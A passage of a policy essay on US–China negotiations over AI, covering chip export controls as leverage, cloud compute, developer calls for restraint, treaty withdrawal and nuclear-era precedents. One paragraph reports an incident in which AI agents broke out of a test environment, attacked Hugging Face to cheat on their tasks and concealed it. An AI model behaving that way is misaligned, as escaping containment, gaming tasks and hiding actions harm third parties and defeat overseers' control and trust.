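Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer. The Japan Times (2025) reported that looser controls on AI chips had been one of Beijing's biggest requests in recent years. Salib and Goldstein propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development and offer to drop the threat in return for a deal that slows both countries.

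Their approach has some support in the historical cases. Japan, South Korea and Iran all accepted limits when outsiders controlled something they wanted. But the threat works only if China believes that accepting a deal would end it. Iraq had little reason to cooperate in the 1990s because American leaders suggested that sanctions would stay whatever it did. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". The United States cannot take that position and also offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint.

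The Trump administration has been willing to bargain for other things. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). That December it approved sales of the more capable H200. Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Each such sale leaves the United States with less to offer in a later agreement on AI.

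Skeptics doubt that China wants chips enough to accept restraint in exchange. In ChinaTalk's interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says Beijing decided that depending on American technology was a bad bet after Washington acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term. The Carnegie Endowment adds that China's drive for self-sufficiency long predates the chip controls, and that the Chinese government intends to keep customers buying from Huawei and use foreign chips to fill the gaps. If so, offering chips can win some concessions now but will probably win fewer each year. Pressure can also lead China to retaliate. When the United States blocked a lower-level chip and raised tariffs in the spring of 2025, China restricted exports of minerals and magnets that American factories needed.

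In Rhodium's scenarios, if Washington let Chinese companies rent computing through American cloud providers, the American lead in computing would shrink from sevenfold in 2027 to between threefold and fivefold in 2030. If Washington strictly enforced its controls, the lead would reach twelvefold in 2027, but by 2030 it could be between fivefold and seventeenfold, depending mainly on how many chips China made itself. Controls therefore give the United States the most leverage in the next year or two.

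Rented computing may be a better inducement than chips, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer that breaks a promise, whereas a chip keeps working. The provider may also be able to see roughly what the customer is doing. China would dislike renting for the same reasons. Baker and colleagues raise another possibility, which is to sell chips on condition that monitors can verify their use. That would replace a ban with something closer to the safeguards that come with nuclear fuel.

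### Developers and the fear of losing control

American developers have been unusually willing to call for limits on their own work. Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei's first essay within a day of its publication in September, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power.

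Martin sees the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down unless its rivals do too. An agreement could therefore protect a company that wanted to be careful. But Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the calls for a slowdown. Chemical companies backed the chemical weapons treaty partly because they expected to lose exports without it. AI developers face no such loss if governments fail to agree, and chipmakers would gain more from extra sales than from limits on training. The developers' own proposals also do not include a foreign veto.

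Much of the new urgency came from an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. The agents also concealed what they were doing. Optimists can compare this with the Cuban missile crisis, which Baker credits with persuading leaders to negotiate seriously about nuclear weapons.

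The comparison holds only in part. In 1962 each government feared the other's weapons, so it needed the other's agreement to be safer. The Hugging Face incident showed that a developer can lose control of its own systems. A government can respond by regulating its own companies, and needs foreign cooperation only if it fears that another country's AI will escape or that its careful companies will fall behind careless ones abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named "runaway AI" as a risk for Trump and Xi to discuss, but it is unclear whether Chinese leaders are worried enough to accept limits.

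### Leaving an agreement

A treaty on AI could easily include a right to leave, but leaving would have different effects than under a missile treaty. A country that left the INF Treaty had to build new missiles, while one that left an AI agreement would still have its chips and researchers. With 100,000 chips, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month, which is shorter than the three months' notice the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

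Being able to recover quickly if the agreement went wrong should make governments less afraid to join, but it also makes each side's promise less valuable to the other. Negotiators could reduce the danger by keeping monitors in place during the notice period, so that nobody could start early without being seen.

### The closest precedents

For the United States, the missile treaties are the closest precedent. It and a rival would follow the same rules, and each could inspect but not veto the other's work. But the superpowers were more evenly matched in nuclear weapons than the United States and China are in computing, and inspectors could identify a banned missile by measuring it. The American position also partly resembles that of 1946, when the United States was ahead and wanted to keep its advantage until controls were working. It later accepted outside approval for its use of pesticides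 and rocket solvents, but much less was at risk.

China's position resembles the Soviet Union's in 1946 in some ways. It is behind, is building its own supply, and has reason to suspect that a freeze would keep it behind. Unlike Stalin's government, it wants something the United States sells, which gives negotiators more to bargain with. That makes Iran's acceptance of limits on centrifuge research in return for sanctions relief a relevant precedent too, although China has a much larger economy and can retaliate. A more hopeful precedent is Gorbachev, who accepted inspections and unequal cuts because he wanted a better relationship with Washington, but no comparable change has happened yet in Beijing.

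States that depend on imported chips are closest to Japan in 1977, which needed American consent to reprocess American fuel. Some already need similar consent. According to Parekh, Washington began requiring licenses for data centers in Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (May 2025) favored using chips as leverage while giving better terms to partners such as India, Israel and Poland. The United States could extend its licenses to cover what buyers train, and many governments would probably accept this rather than go without chips.

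Like Japan, these countries can bargain. The United Arab Emirates obtained plans for a huge data center campus with American companies and promised matching investment in the United States, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. American officials said the deal would keep the region from relying on Chinese technology. Their fear of that reliance gives buyers some leverage to resist strict conditions, and buyers will have more if China starts producing enough chips to export.
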